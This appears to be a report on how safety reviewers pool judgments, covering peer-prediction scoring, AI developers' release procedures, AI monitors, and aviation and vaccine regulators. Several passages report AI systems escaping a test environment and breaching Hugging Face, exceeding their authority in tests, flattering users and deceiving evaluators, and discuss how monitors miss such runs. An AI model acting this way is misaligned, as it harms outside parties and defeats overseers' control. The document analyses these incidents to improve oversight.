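*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method mainly by asking people whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist. People whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they had a competing incentive to exaggerate. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. When the scores determined a donation to charity, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% in the control group. The true rate is unknown, but few people would confess to fraud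 they had not committed.

These tests show that the payments can make people more honest about what they know or have done, but not that the payments make people's judgments more accurate.

### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to choose an answer for the group. It selects the answer that more people give than the group predicted.

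If the system in the example is unsafe, 60% of reviewers say "safe", so a majority vote gets it wrong. The reassured reviewers expect 29% of the group to say "unsafe" and the worried ones expect 33%, which averages to about 30%. The actual share is 40%, which is higher than expected, so the rule correctly picks "unsafe". If the system is safe, only 20% say "unsafe", which is lower than the expected share of about 30%, so the rule picks "safe".

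In effect, the rule lowers the share of "unsafe" votes needed to reject the system from a half to 30%. An organiser who knew how often unsafe systems look reassuring could set that threshold herself, but the rule gets it from the reviewers' predictions. In smaller groups, chance affects the result:

| Reviewers | Safe system judged unsafe, majority vote | Safe system judged unsafe, surprisingly popular rule | Unsafe system judged safe, majority vote | Unsafe system judged safe, surprisingly popular rule |
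|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2% | 26% | 73% | 23% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 11% | 85% | 15% |
| 99 | under 0.1% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

Adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to approve an unsafe system, because each reviewer is more likely than not to see reassuring evidence about it. With nine reviewers, the rule catches most unsafe systems but also rejects a quarter of the safe ones.

Prelec and colleagues prove that asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Suppose two-thirds of a large group answer "yes" to a question and are 67% sure, while the rest answer "no" and are 83% sure. This could happen if people had leaned 7 to 5 towards "yes" beforehand, and would vote "yes" 95% of the time if it were right and 67% of the time if it were wrong. Since two-thirds did vote "yes", the right answer would be "no". But it could also happen if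 they had leaned 2 to 1 towards "no", and would vote "yes" 67% of the time if it were right and 17% of the time if it were wrong. The right answer would then be "yes". The votes and confidence are the same in both cases, but people would predict that more than two-thirds will vote "yes" in the first case and fewer than two-thirds in the second.

### How the rule performed

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, counting a question again each time they put it to a new group:

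| Questions | People |
|---|---|
| Whether each US state's largest city is its capital (50 questions, asked of three groups) | 51 business students at MIT, 32 students at Princeton and 33 other people at MIT |
| General knowledge, true or false (80 questions) | 39 online workers |
| Whether a skin lesion is malignant (80 images) | 25 dermatologists |
| Whether an artwork is worth more than $30,000 (90 artworks, shown to two groups) | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students |

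Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on the state capitals, with 48% fewer errors. These questions suited it unusually well because many people assume that a state's largest city is its capital, and those who know better expect others to make that mistake. On general knowledge questions, the reduction was only 14%. People mostly predicted that the group would split fairly evenly on these, which gave the rule little basis for overturning a majority.

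The rule corrects for knowledge that everyone shares, as the artworks show. Most art sells for less than $30,000, so people tend to guess low when they see an unfamiliar work. The average professional had about a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but the majority of the professionals did so only about 10% of the time. Voting gives shared knowledge too much weight, as it does in a hidden profile. Under the rule, a work needed about 25% of the votes to be judged expensive. The rule could help a committee in which most members rely on the same reassuring facts and a few know something else.

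The rule's advantage over simple methods that use confidence is less certain. It made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence, which is similar to averaging people's probabilities. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were more confident on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. Small tests may often miss a real advantage. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations with 30 people and 50 questions, the rule beat a majority vote by a statistically significant margin in only 40% of studies.

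Forecasting is a harder test because nobody can already know the answer. In a 2020 paper, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested the rule on predictions of American football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when they applied it to people who had shown expertise. The gain was much smaller than on questions about state capitals, and a safety committee's question is usually closer to a forecast.

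### Empty answers, collusion and confusion

Honesty may not earn people the highest score under peer prediction. In the product example, if everyone says "good" without trying the product, each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 if everyone is honest. Miller and colleagues show how to make the payments add up to zero, so that the group can't increase its total payment this way, but its members would still save the effort of trying the product.

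In 2014, Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams tested peer prediction in an online game with repeated rounds. Players paid this way learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, even in versions designed to make that unattractive. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful. The payments may therefore do harm when people would have been honest anyway.

Asking people many questions makes it less rewarding to agree without judging each one. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed rewarding two people when their answers to the same question match and subtracting a penalty when their answers to different questions match. If two reviewers always say "safe", the reward and the penalty cancel out. This method requires a set of similar questions, which a committee making one unusual decision doesn't have.

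People can still coordinate on something easy to see. Reviewers of a long safety report might all base their answers on the summary, or on the developer's reputation. Their reports would vary from case to case and predict one another well, but nobody would have examined the evidence. Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that peer prediction can't rule this out when people have cues that are so easy to see. They favoured having a trusted evaluator check a sample of the cases and paying people for agreeing with the evaluator. An organiser can do this for safety reviews if she can get somebody to repeat a few of them thoroughly.

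To discourage collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until everyone has reported and then choosing at random whose reports to compare. This makes it harder for two friends to arrange matching answers, but it doesn't help if the whole group colludes.

Members can manipulate the surprisingly popular rule in a different way, by lying about their predictions. Suppose six of ten reviewers say "safe" and four say "unsafe", and all of them predict the group's answers as in the earlier example. The average prediction for "safe" is 70%, which is higher than the actual share of 60%, so the rule picks "unsafe". If two of the six instead predict that nobody will say "safe", the average prediction falls to 55%. The actual share is now higher than predicted, so the rule picks "safe". Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by using the Bayesian truth serum to set payments, though a member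 with a large stake in approval might not care about the payment.

The rule can also fail when honest reviewers overestimate how well their tests detect danger. Suppose they believe that only 30% of reviewers would see reassuring evidence about an unsafe system, when in fact 60% would. If the system is unsafe, they expect on average that about 56% of the group will say "safe". The actual figure is 60%, so the rule wrongly picks "safe". This mistake is especially likely with a new technology, because nobody has seen enough failures to know how often a dangerous system passes its tests.

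Peer prediction has a similar weakness. If a rater thinks the organiser's estimates are wrong, she may misreport her evidence so that the forecast derived from her report is closer to her own. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters state their own assumptions, preferably before they examine the product. None of the methods can correct an error that everyone shares, because the scores are calculated without the true answer.

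Participants may also not understand or trust the payments. An honest rater sometimes gets a low score by chance and may conclude that honesty isn't rewarded. Few people would check the proof, so Miller and colleagues recommend asking independent experts to vouch for the system. Participants may not need to understand the payments fully. In Weaver and Prelec's study, people who received the payments without an explanation claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from experience. A committee that meets a few times a year would learn much more slowly.

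### Language models as participants

Researchers have recently begun to use peer prediction on language models. Evaluators face the same problem with these models when they can't tell whether an answer is true, and a model that knows more than its evaluator may be able to mislead her. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several models answer the same question. They then used another model, which they call the expert, to calculate how probable one model's answer, B, was before and after reading another model's answer, A. The model that wrote A scores

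ln P(B | A) − ln P(B)

If reading A raises the expert's probability for B's exact wording from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. Each model's total is the sum of these scores across the other answers. The expert has to predict text but doesn't have to identify the true answer, so it can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. A good answer can help it predict even bad ones, much as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes.

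This formula also removes the reward for empty agreement. If every model always gives the same answer, an expert that expects that answer can predict B just as well without reading A, so all scores are zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score, as long as the models and experts have the same expectations about one another's answers. If their expectations differ, honesty is still approximately best when the pool is large and varied enough.

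Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, the second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy. This training worked better than training on a judge model's direct verdicts on the answers, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

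In another experiment, researchers instructed some copies of a model to deceive and others to be honest, then tested how well the scores distinguished them. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, direct judging did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

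These results are promising for evaluators who have to assess systems more capable than the ones they trust. But the questions had known answers, and the deceptive models in the second experiment had been told to deceive and were not looking for ways to raise their scores. The proofs cover a model that deceives without colluding with others, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research. Collusion may be easier for copies of one model than for strangers on a website. Even without colluding, models with similar training may make the same mistakes and so be good at predicting one another's wrong answers.

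Models can assess one another without using peer prediction. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), for example, each model ranks a set of anonymous answers that includes its own. This uses many judges instead of one, but still relies on the models' ability to recognise a good answer.

Peer prediction also takes more computing than direct judging. Qiu and colleagues estimate that scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on their full set of questions takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a direct judge to assess one such model. The scores are only relative, so a developer could use them to check whether a new model answers more truthfully than the previous one, but not whether either model is safe enough to release.

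## Release decisions inside AI developers

At the leading AI developers, people still decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Staff test it and write up the results, and a few senior people approve or refuse the release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for this process, which describe tests and safeguards at length but give little guidance on how reviewers should form and share their opinions.

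### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. OpenAI defines two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that crosses the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model, having decided in advance which scores would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, and a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections.

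Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. It can ask for deeper testing, call for stronger safeguards or recommend release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI does not state who writes the reports, whether members of the group record their own judgments before they talk, whether they vote, or what happens to a minority opinion. Members could form their own view of a model's abilities from the Capabilities Report, which consists of test results and notes on how to interpret them. But the Safeguards Report includes an assessment of the remaining risk, which is what the members have to judge. The chief executive or a deputy appoints the members and their chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who wants to stay has some reason to care what they think of her opinion.

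OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is looser than the 2025 wording, under which the group reviews every covered release.

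Under Anthropic's earlier policy, which applied until February 2026, staff wrote a report arguing that a model was still far enough from a danger threshold and recommending what to do about release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided. Anyone asked for feedback on the report therefore read its conclusion before giving their own view. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company instead publishes Risk Reports, which give its overall assessment of the risk and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify it. Outside experts review some of these reports, again after the company has reached its own view.

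Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025) requires a governance body to approve a model's safety case before general release if the model has reached a critical capability level. According to Google's technical reports on Gemini, a group outside the development team runs some of the safety tests and keeps the questions from the developers. This makes the test results more trustworthy, but the framework does not specify how members of the governance body should reach their judgments.

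A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. All three companies now favour something like it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before certain kinds of frontier training run continue, with full safety cases as the eventual aim. The format makes weak steps in the reasoning easier to find, but it also shows reviewers the desired conclusion from the first page, which is the problem Ottaviani and Sørensen identified in panels that start out leaning towards approval.

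### Whether such decisions have cascaded

The risk of cascades in release decisions is a hypothesis, because nobody has published evidence that one has occurred, either within a company or between companies. An investigator would need to know what each reviewer believed before hearing the others, and the companies don't publish records of this, if they keep them. In the better-documented cases where a warning failed to stop a release or an accident, the cause seems to have been something else.

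In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but automated tests and trials with users had looked good. The people in charge knew about the testers' doubts and launched anyway, so this was not an information cascade, in which the testers would have kept their doubts to themselves.

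Before Google released its chatbot Bard in 2023, reviewers concluded that it was not ready and their manager overruled them, according to Bloomberg. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited launch. If Bloomberg's account is right, the failure came more from the manager's authority than from people inferring the answer from each other's judgments, and senior leaders received the reviewers' judgment only after she had edited it.

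A third case looks most like a shared mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. It is unclear from public accounts whether everyone at OpenAI made that underestimate or a few engineers doubted it. Collecting estimates privately would have revealed any such doubts, but would have produced the same answer if everyone had made the same mistake.

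Still, release reviews could produce a cascade because they come in sequence. A reviewer at OpenAI who considers outside release knows that the model has already passed a review for internal use. Under the 2025 framework, a smaller model derived from one that stayed below the High threshold also generally needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to expect a jump in ability. If every review were only as reliable as one signal in the basic cascade model, two passes would outweigh a worrying result in the third. Real reviews are not equally reliable, since later ones can draw on more testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company first judged that its new model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and after further tests concluded that it did.

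A cascade between companies would require one developer to think its own model safer because a rival had released something similar. Published policies do take rivals' releases into account, but for a different reason. OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change publicly and that it stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful companies could set the pace. In both policies, a rival's release affects how much a developer's own release would change the world's total risk, but it isn't evidence that the developer's model is harmless.

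The result could look much like a cascade, with one company after another relaxing its rules and pointing to the last. Requiring extra approval is a sensible check on this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on such a comparison with others, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors.

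Companies can also learn legitimately from rivals. If a similar model has been in public use for six months and nobody has used it to cause harm, that is evidence about the outcome of releasing such a model, as well as about the rival's choice. It is weaker evidence about dangers that take longer than six months to appear or that victims seldom trace to a model.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has used surveys of its employees to help decide whether a model needs stronger protections. Its policy used to have a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. By February 2026, its models did so well on the automated tests that the results could no longer rule out that they had reached this threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic wrote that it had concluded the model was below the threshold mainly from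 a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Even a perfectly run survey of 16 people would leave considerable doubt. If 17% of comparable staff believed the model could do the job, a random sample of that size would include none of them about one time in twenty. The sample was probably not random either. For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 people, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool. They knew the model well, but they had also chosen to rely on it.

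The system cards don't record whether people answered before discussing the question with colleagues. Even if they had, answering privately would have done little to reduce the errors they shared from working for the same company and using the same model for similar tasks. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 16 answers would be about as informative as three independent ones.

In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic had not discussed these answers with the respondents, but suspected that the numbers would fall if it did, as they had for the previous model. The zero published for Opus 4.6 was therefore apparently recorded after such discussions.

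There are good reasons to clear up misunderstandings, but questioning only the people who gave one answer can skew the count. Suppose 5 of 20 employees believe a model has crossed the threshold, and a fifth of each camp misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. One believer then says no and three sceptics say yes, which makes seven yes answers. If the organiser questions only those seven, the three sceptics correct themselves and the count falls to four. Questioning everybody would give the correct count of five. A conversation with the organiser may also put pressure on someone who understood the question but holds an inconvenient view.

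Anthropic could fix most of these problems with little effort by collecting written probabilities, following up with everyone on the same terms, and publishing the answers from before and after the follow-up. The question is also out of date. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, the company assesses whether models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI is likely to have doubled the pace of progress. Few employees can see enough of the company to judge from their own work whether the pace has doubled because of AI.

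### The release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authority. OpenAI later said it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

The decision is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a scheduled release, even at considerable commercial cost. It reveals much less about how OpenAI pools its reviewers' private doubts, because OpenAI has not said who first objected, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone disagreed. When a model repeatedly exceeds its authority in tests, every reviewer sees the same evidence, so there may have been little private information to lose. The procedures in this report matter more when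 the tests look fine but one person has noticed something odd, as with GPT-4o.

The timing also makes the decision hard to interpret. Days earlier, another model had reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. A company under that much scrutiny might have refused to release a model it would have released in the spring. Reviewers who recommended caution partly because everyone around them had become cautious would also be herding, though in a safer direction.

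Nobody can score the judgments of those who favoured or opposed release, because the public never used the model. OpenAI could still have recorded forecasts about things it would observe, such as how often the model would exceed its authority after another month of training.

### Changing the review

Several of the remedies fit into OpenAI's process without changing who decides. The added times given below are rough estimates, since no developer has published figures.

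| Change | Where it would apply | Time | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed probability estimates | Before the Safety Advisory Group discusses the reports | Under an hour per member | A court could obtain the figures |
| Executives speak last | The group's meeting and the chief executive's decision | None, unless a launch date has to move | None |
| Evidence before conclusions | Circulation of the Safeguards Report or safety case | A day or more of extra reading | More people handle dangerous test material |
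| Recorded minority opinions | The recommendation to the chief executive and the board | A few hours per dissenter | Colleagues may identify the dissenter |
| Forecasts scored against incidents | The written justification for a release | An hour or two, plus someone to judge the outcomes | Forecasters need access to incident reports |

Sealed estimates need a precise question. If members are asked "Is it safe?", they can all answer yes while meaning different things by "safe". A better question would be how likely the model is, within three months of release, to take an unauthorised action that harms somebody outside the company. Once the estimates are in, the chair can ask the member with the highest estimate to speak first.

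The chair of the Safety Advisory Group can easily speak last, but this is harder for a chief executive, who already reveals an opinion by setting a launch date. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the launch of GPT-4o before safety testing began. The company replied that it had not cut corners, but the reviewers must have had little doubt about which answer their employer wanted. For the rule to work, executives would have to wait to set a date until the reviewers had recorded their estimates.

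OpenAI could send reviewers the test results, wait for their estimates and only then release the section on remaining risk. Reviewers would have to do more of the analysis themselves. For biological weapons in particular, the raw results may be too dangerous to circulate widely, so a few reviewers with clearance could read them in full and describe them to the others without giving a conclusion.

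OpenAI already documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. OpenAI could add to this record a paragraph written by anyone who disagrees, and send it unedited to the chief executive and the board's safety committee. This would have prevented the kind of rewriting that Bloomberg described at Google. The summary for employees could include the dissenting argument without naming its author.

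Lawyers may object to records of reviewers' private judgments more strongly than engineers do. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A memo in which a reviewer gave a 30% chance of serious harm would help the plaintiff in such a case. The same memo could help the company if it had responded carefully to the reviewer's concern. But a reviewer who expects to see her estimate in court may write down a lower number, which would defeat the purpose of collecting private judgments.

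Scored forecasts would require the least new paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, already commits the company to document why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. A reviewer could attach a probability and a date to each condition. Disasters are too rare to use for scoring forecasts, but smaller incidents may be common enough. California alleges 80 incidents involving a loss of control at OpenAI. If that count is roughly correct, a company could learn within a year or two whose warnings deserved more weight.

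### Speaking up outside the meeting

Employees can use a developer's reporting channel to raise warnings that did not come out in the review. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of its Preparedness Framework, or about how the company applies it, and promises to investigate. Anthropic updated its policy in February 2026, adding more ways to report violations of its safety rules and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route should help employees who are unsure, since many would hesitate to accuse their employer.

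Employees had reasons not to trust such promises. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to allow criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators.

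California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their directors about the reports at least quarterly. In August 2026, the European Union began legally protecting people who report breaches of its AI Act.

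The Californian protection covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who finds a problem may have to rely on other laws. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars of damage.

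A reviewer who would put the chance of harm at 15% when the report implies 5% may not meet that standard. She has seen no violation and may even support the release. Most of the information lost in a cascade is this kind of doubt, and it belongs in the minutes of the review meeting. If the only formal way to express it is a complaint to the attorney general, she will probably say nothing.

Outside assessors might hear such doubts in conversation, but the terms of their work can prevent them from reporting what they heard. Apollo Research is one of the firms now assessing OpenAI's models from the inside. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that.

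### AI models as reviewers

AI models now do some of the reviewing. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers of monitoring at OpenAI. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents examine the full record and decide whether a person should step in. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was to be expected, because OpenAI had designed the system with that incident in mind. The September escape is a fairer test, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

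The benefit of using three layers depends on how they are combined. Suppose each one catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If the system alerts a person only when all three agree, it catches 73% of dangerous runs and almost never raises a false alarm. If any one of them can trigger an alert, it catches 99.9%, but about 3% of harmless runs produce a false alarm. Having each layer examine only what the previous one flagged is equivalent to requiring all three to agree, because later layers never check a run that the first one passed.

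The errors are unlikely to be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company resembled each other more, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies built them.

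If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous runs and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5% of those runs. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 1%. A developer could measure the actual figure by asking a red team, whose job is to attack the system, to plant dangerous behaviour and counting how often both monitors miss it. OpenAI's framework already suggests testing single monitors this way.

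A model may also be too lenient when it judges related models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. It also found that mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved. Both problems apply when a company uses its previous model to review its newest one.

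Showing the reviewers one another's verdicts also creates a risk that they will conform to wrong ones. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Weng, Chen and Wang placed models among other agents that gave wrong answers, and every model they tested tended to conform, some much more than others. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) that discussion between models could lower their accuracy, because models often gave up correct answers to agree with a peer. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li concluded that majority voting accounted for most of the benefit attributed to discussion. In their mathematical model of debate, the expected chance that an agent is right does not change from one round to the next.

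These studies used general-knowledge and reasoning questions and models much weaker than today's, so the size of the effects may not carry over to safety reviews. But the 2026 study in which debate helped human judges but not weaker AI models supports the same conclusion, and cascades don't depend on reviewers being weak or timid. *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves that even ideally rational software agents fall into a cascade, in a version of the basic model where each agent's private signal is a language model's reading of some text.

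Their remedy is to have each agent publish its reading until the shared belief is strong enough, and only then let agents act on it. This resembles the planner's rule of delaying a cascade, but here the planner can program the agents to obey. An automated safety review could go further and collect every verdict separately before combining them, since delay does no harm to a model. The drawback is the extra computing time. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing that a run needs. Running every reviewer on every transcript would therefore take a lot of computing.

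Developers also use AI to prepare evidence for human reviewers. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model to debug the tests they were running on it, partly because they were short of time. The company now warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and that developers should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Reviewers who all read a summary written by the model under review would share any error in it, even if they recorded their estimates privately.

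Using an AI reviewer from another company would reduce some of these shared errors, but the best models are similar enough to limit the benefit. The developer would also have to send a rival the records of an unreleased model. It could avoid that by running an openly published model on its own computers, or by having people check a random sample of the transcripts that every AI reviewer had passed.

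## Safety judgments by regulators and outside evaluators

Government institutes, contractors and nonprofit groups outside the AI companies also test whether models are safe, often knowing what the developer or another tester has already concluded. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have worked this way for decades. In two recent scares, one authority after another took the same step within days. Some had their own evidence, some seem to have copied their neighbours, and some acted on new data available to several of them.

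### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, less than five months after a Lion Air plane of the same type crashed off Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people. China's aviation authority grounded the type the next day. By the end of 12 March, Britain, the European Union and many other countries had done the same. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, did not ground it until 13 March.

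The groundings look like a cascade because regulators acted before anyone had read the flight recorders from the second crash. China's regulator cited facts that everyone knew, mainly that both planes were nearly new and had crashed soon after take-off. Britain's said it was acting as a precaution because it lacked recorder data. On 12 March, the FAA said no other authority had given it data that would justify grounding the model.

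But the authorities could also have reached the same decision independently. The aircraft type had made roughly 600,000 flights. If airliners of its generation have one fatal crash in every five million flights, the chance of two or more in that many flights is less than 1%. An authority that did this calculation, and that feared a third crash much more than a needless grounding, had enough reason to ground the aircraft without following anyone else. Whether or not the authorities copied one another, their agreement added little to the public facts, so a passenger who counted forty groundings as forty separate expert findings would have been overconfident.

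Canada and the United States acted on new evidence. On 13 March, Canada's transport minister grounded the plane after his experts studied satellite tracking data suggesting that the two flights had climbed and descended in similar ways. The FAA followed within hours, citing the satellite data and evidence from the crash site. Both were under heavy public pressure by then, so the data may not have been the only reason.

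The FAA, the last authority to ground the plane, held some of the most useful private evidence. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that about 15 more such crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime of roughly 45 years if Boeing did not fix the plane's software. The agency let the plane fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and the estimate became public only in December 2019. Until the second crash, other authorities could see the FAA's choice but not the estimate behind it, much as the fourth panel member can see a vote but not the signal behind it.

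When the Boeing 737 MAX was new, foreign authorities accepted much of the FAA's certification work instead of repeating it, and the FAA had delegated part of that work to Boeing's own staff. Approvals from many countries therefore rested largely on one assessment. After the plane was grounded, the European agency carried out its own review and test flights before letting it fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

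### Suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine

Two years later, European governments faced a similar choice about AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Austria suspended one batch on 10 March 2021 after a vaccinated person developed several blood clots and died, according to *A Social Network Analysis of Twitter Data*. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* reports that 17 of the 27 EU member states had suspended the vaccine by 16 March. Two days later, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the whole EU, advised that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Most countries then resumed using it after a pause of about a week.

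Some authorities had evidence of their own. Germany stopped using the vaccine on 15 March after its vaccine institute counted seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people. The institute would normally have expected about one case, and at that rate seven or more would occur by chance about one time in 12,000. Doctors in Denmark and Norway had also seen unusual cases.

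Italy, France and Spain suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine within hours of Germany in March 2021. Nicola Magrini, who ran Italy's medicines agency, told a newspaper that his country's decision was political and was made because Germany, France and others had stopped. Italy copied other countries, but this may not have been an information cascade. A minister who keeps vaccinating after neighbouring countries have stopped will be blamed for the next death, so he has a reason to stop even if he believes the vaccine is safe.

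| Authority | Date | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| China, 737 MAX | 11 March 2019 | Public similarities between the two crashes |
| Britain, 737 MAX | 12 March 2019 | The same facts, and the lack of recorder data |
| Canada, 737 MAX | 13 March 2019 | New satellite data |
| United States, 737 MAX | 13 March 2019 | The satellite data and evidence from the crash site |
| Denmark, vaccine | 11 March 2021 | Reports of clots, including a death in Denmark |
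| Germany, vaccine | 15 March 2021 | Its own count of a rare kind of clot |
| Italy, vaccine | 15 March 2021 | Mainly other countries' decisions, by Magrini's account |

For most countries, nobody can fill in the last column with confidence. *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* criticises the lack of transparency about how governments decided, and notes that their decisions were far from uniform. Ten EU states had not suspended the vaccine by 16 March. According to *‘Erring on the side of rare events’*, ten European countries had earlier refused to give it to people over 65, despite the EMA's recommendation. National authorities were evidently willing to depart from the EMA's view, whereas in a strict cascade everyone follows the consensus.

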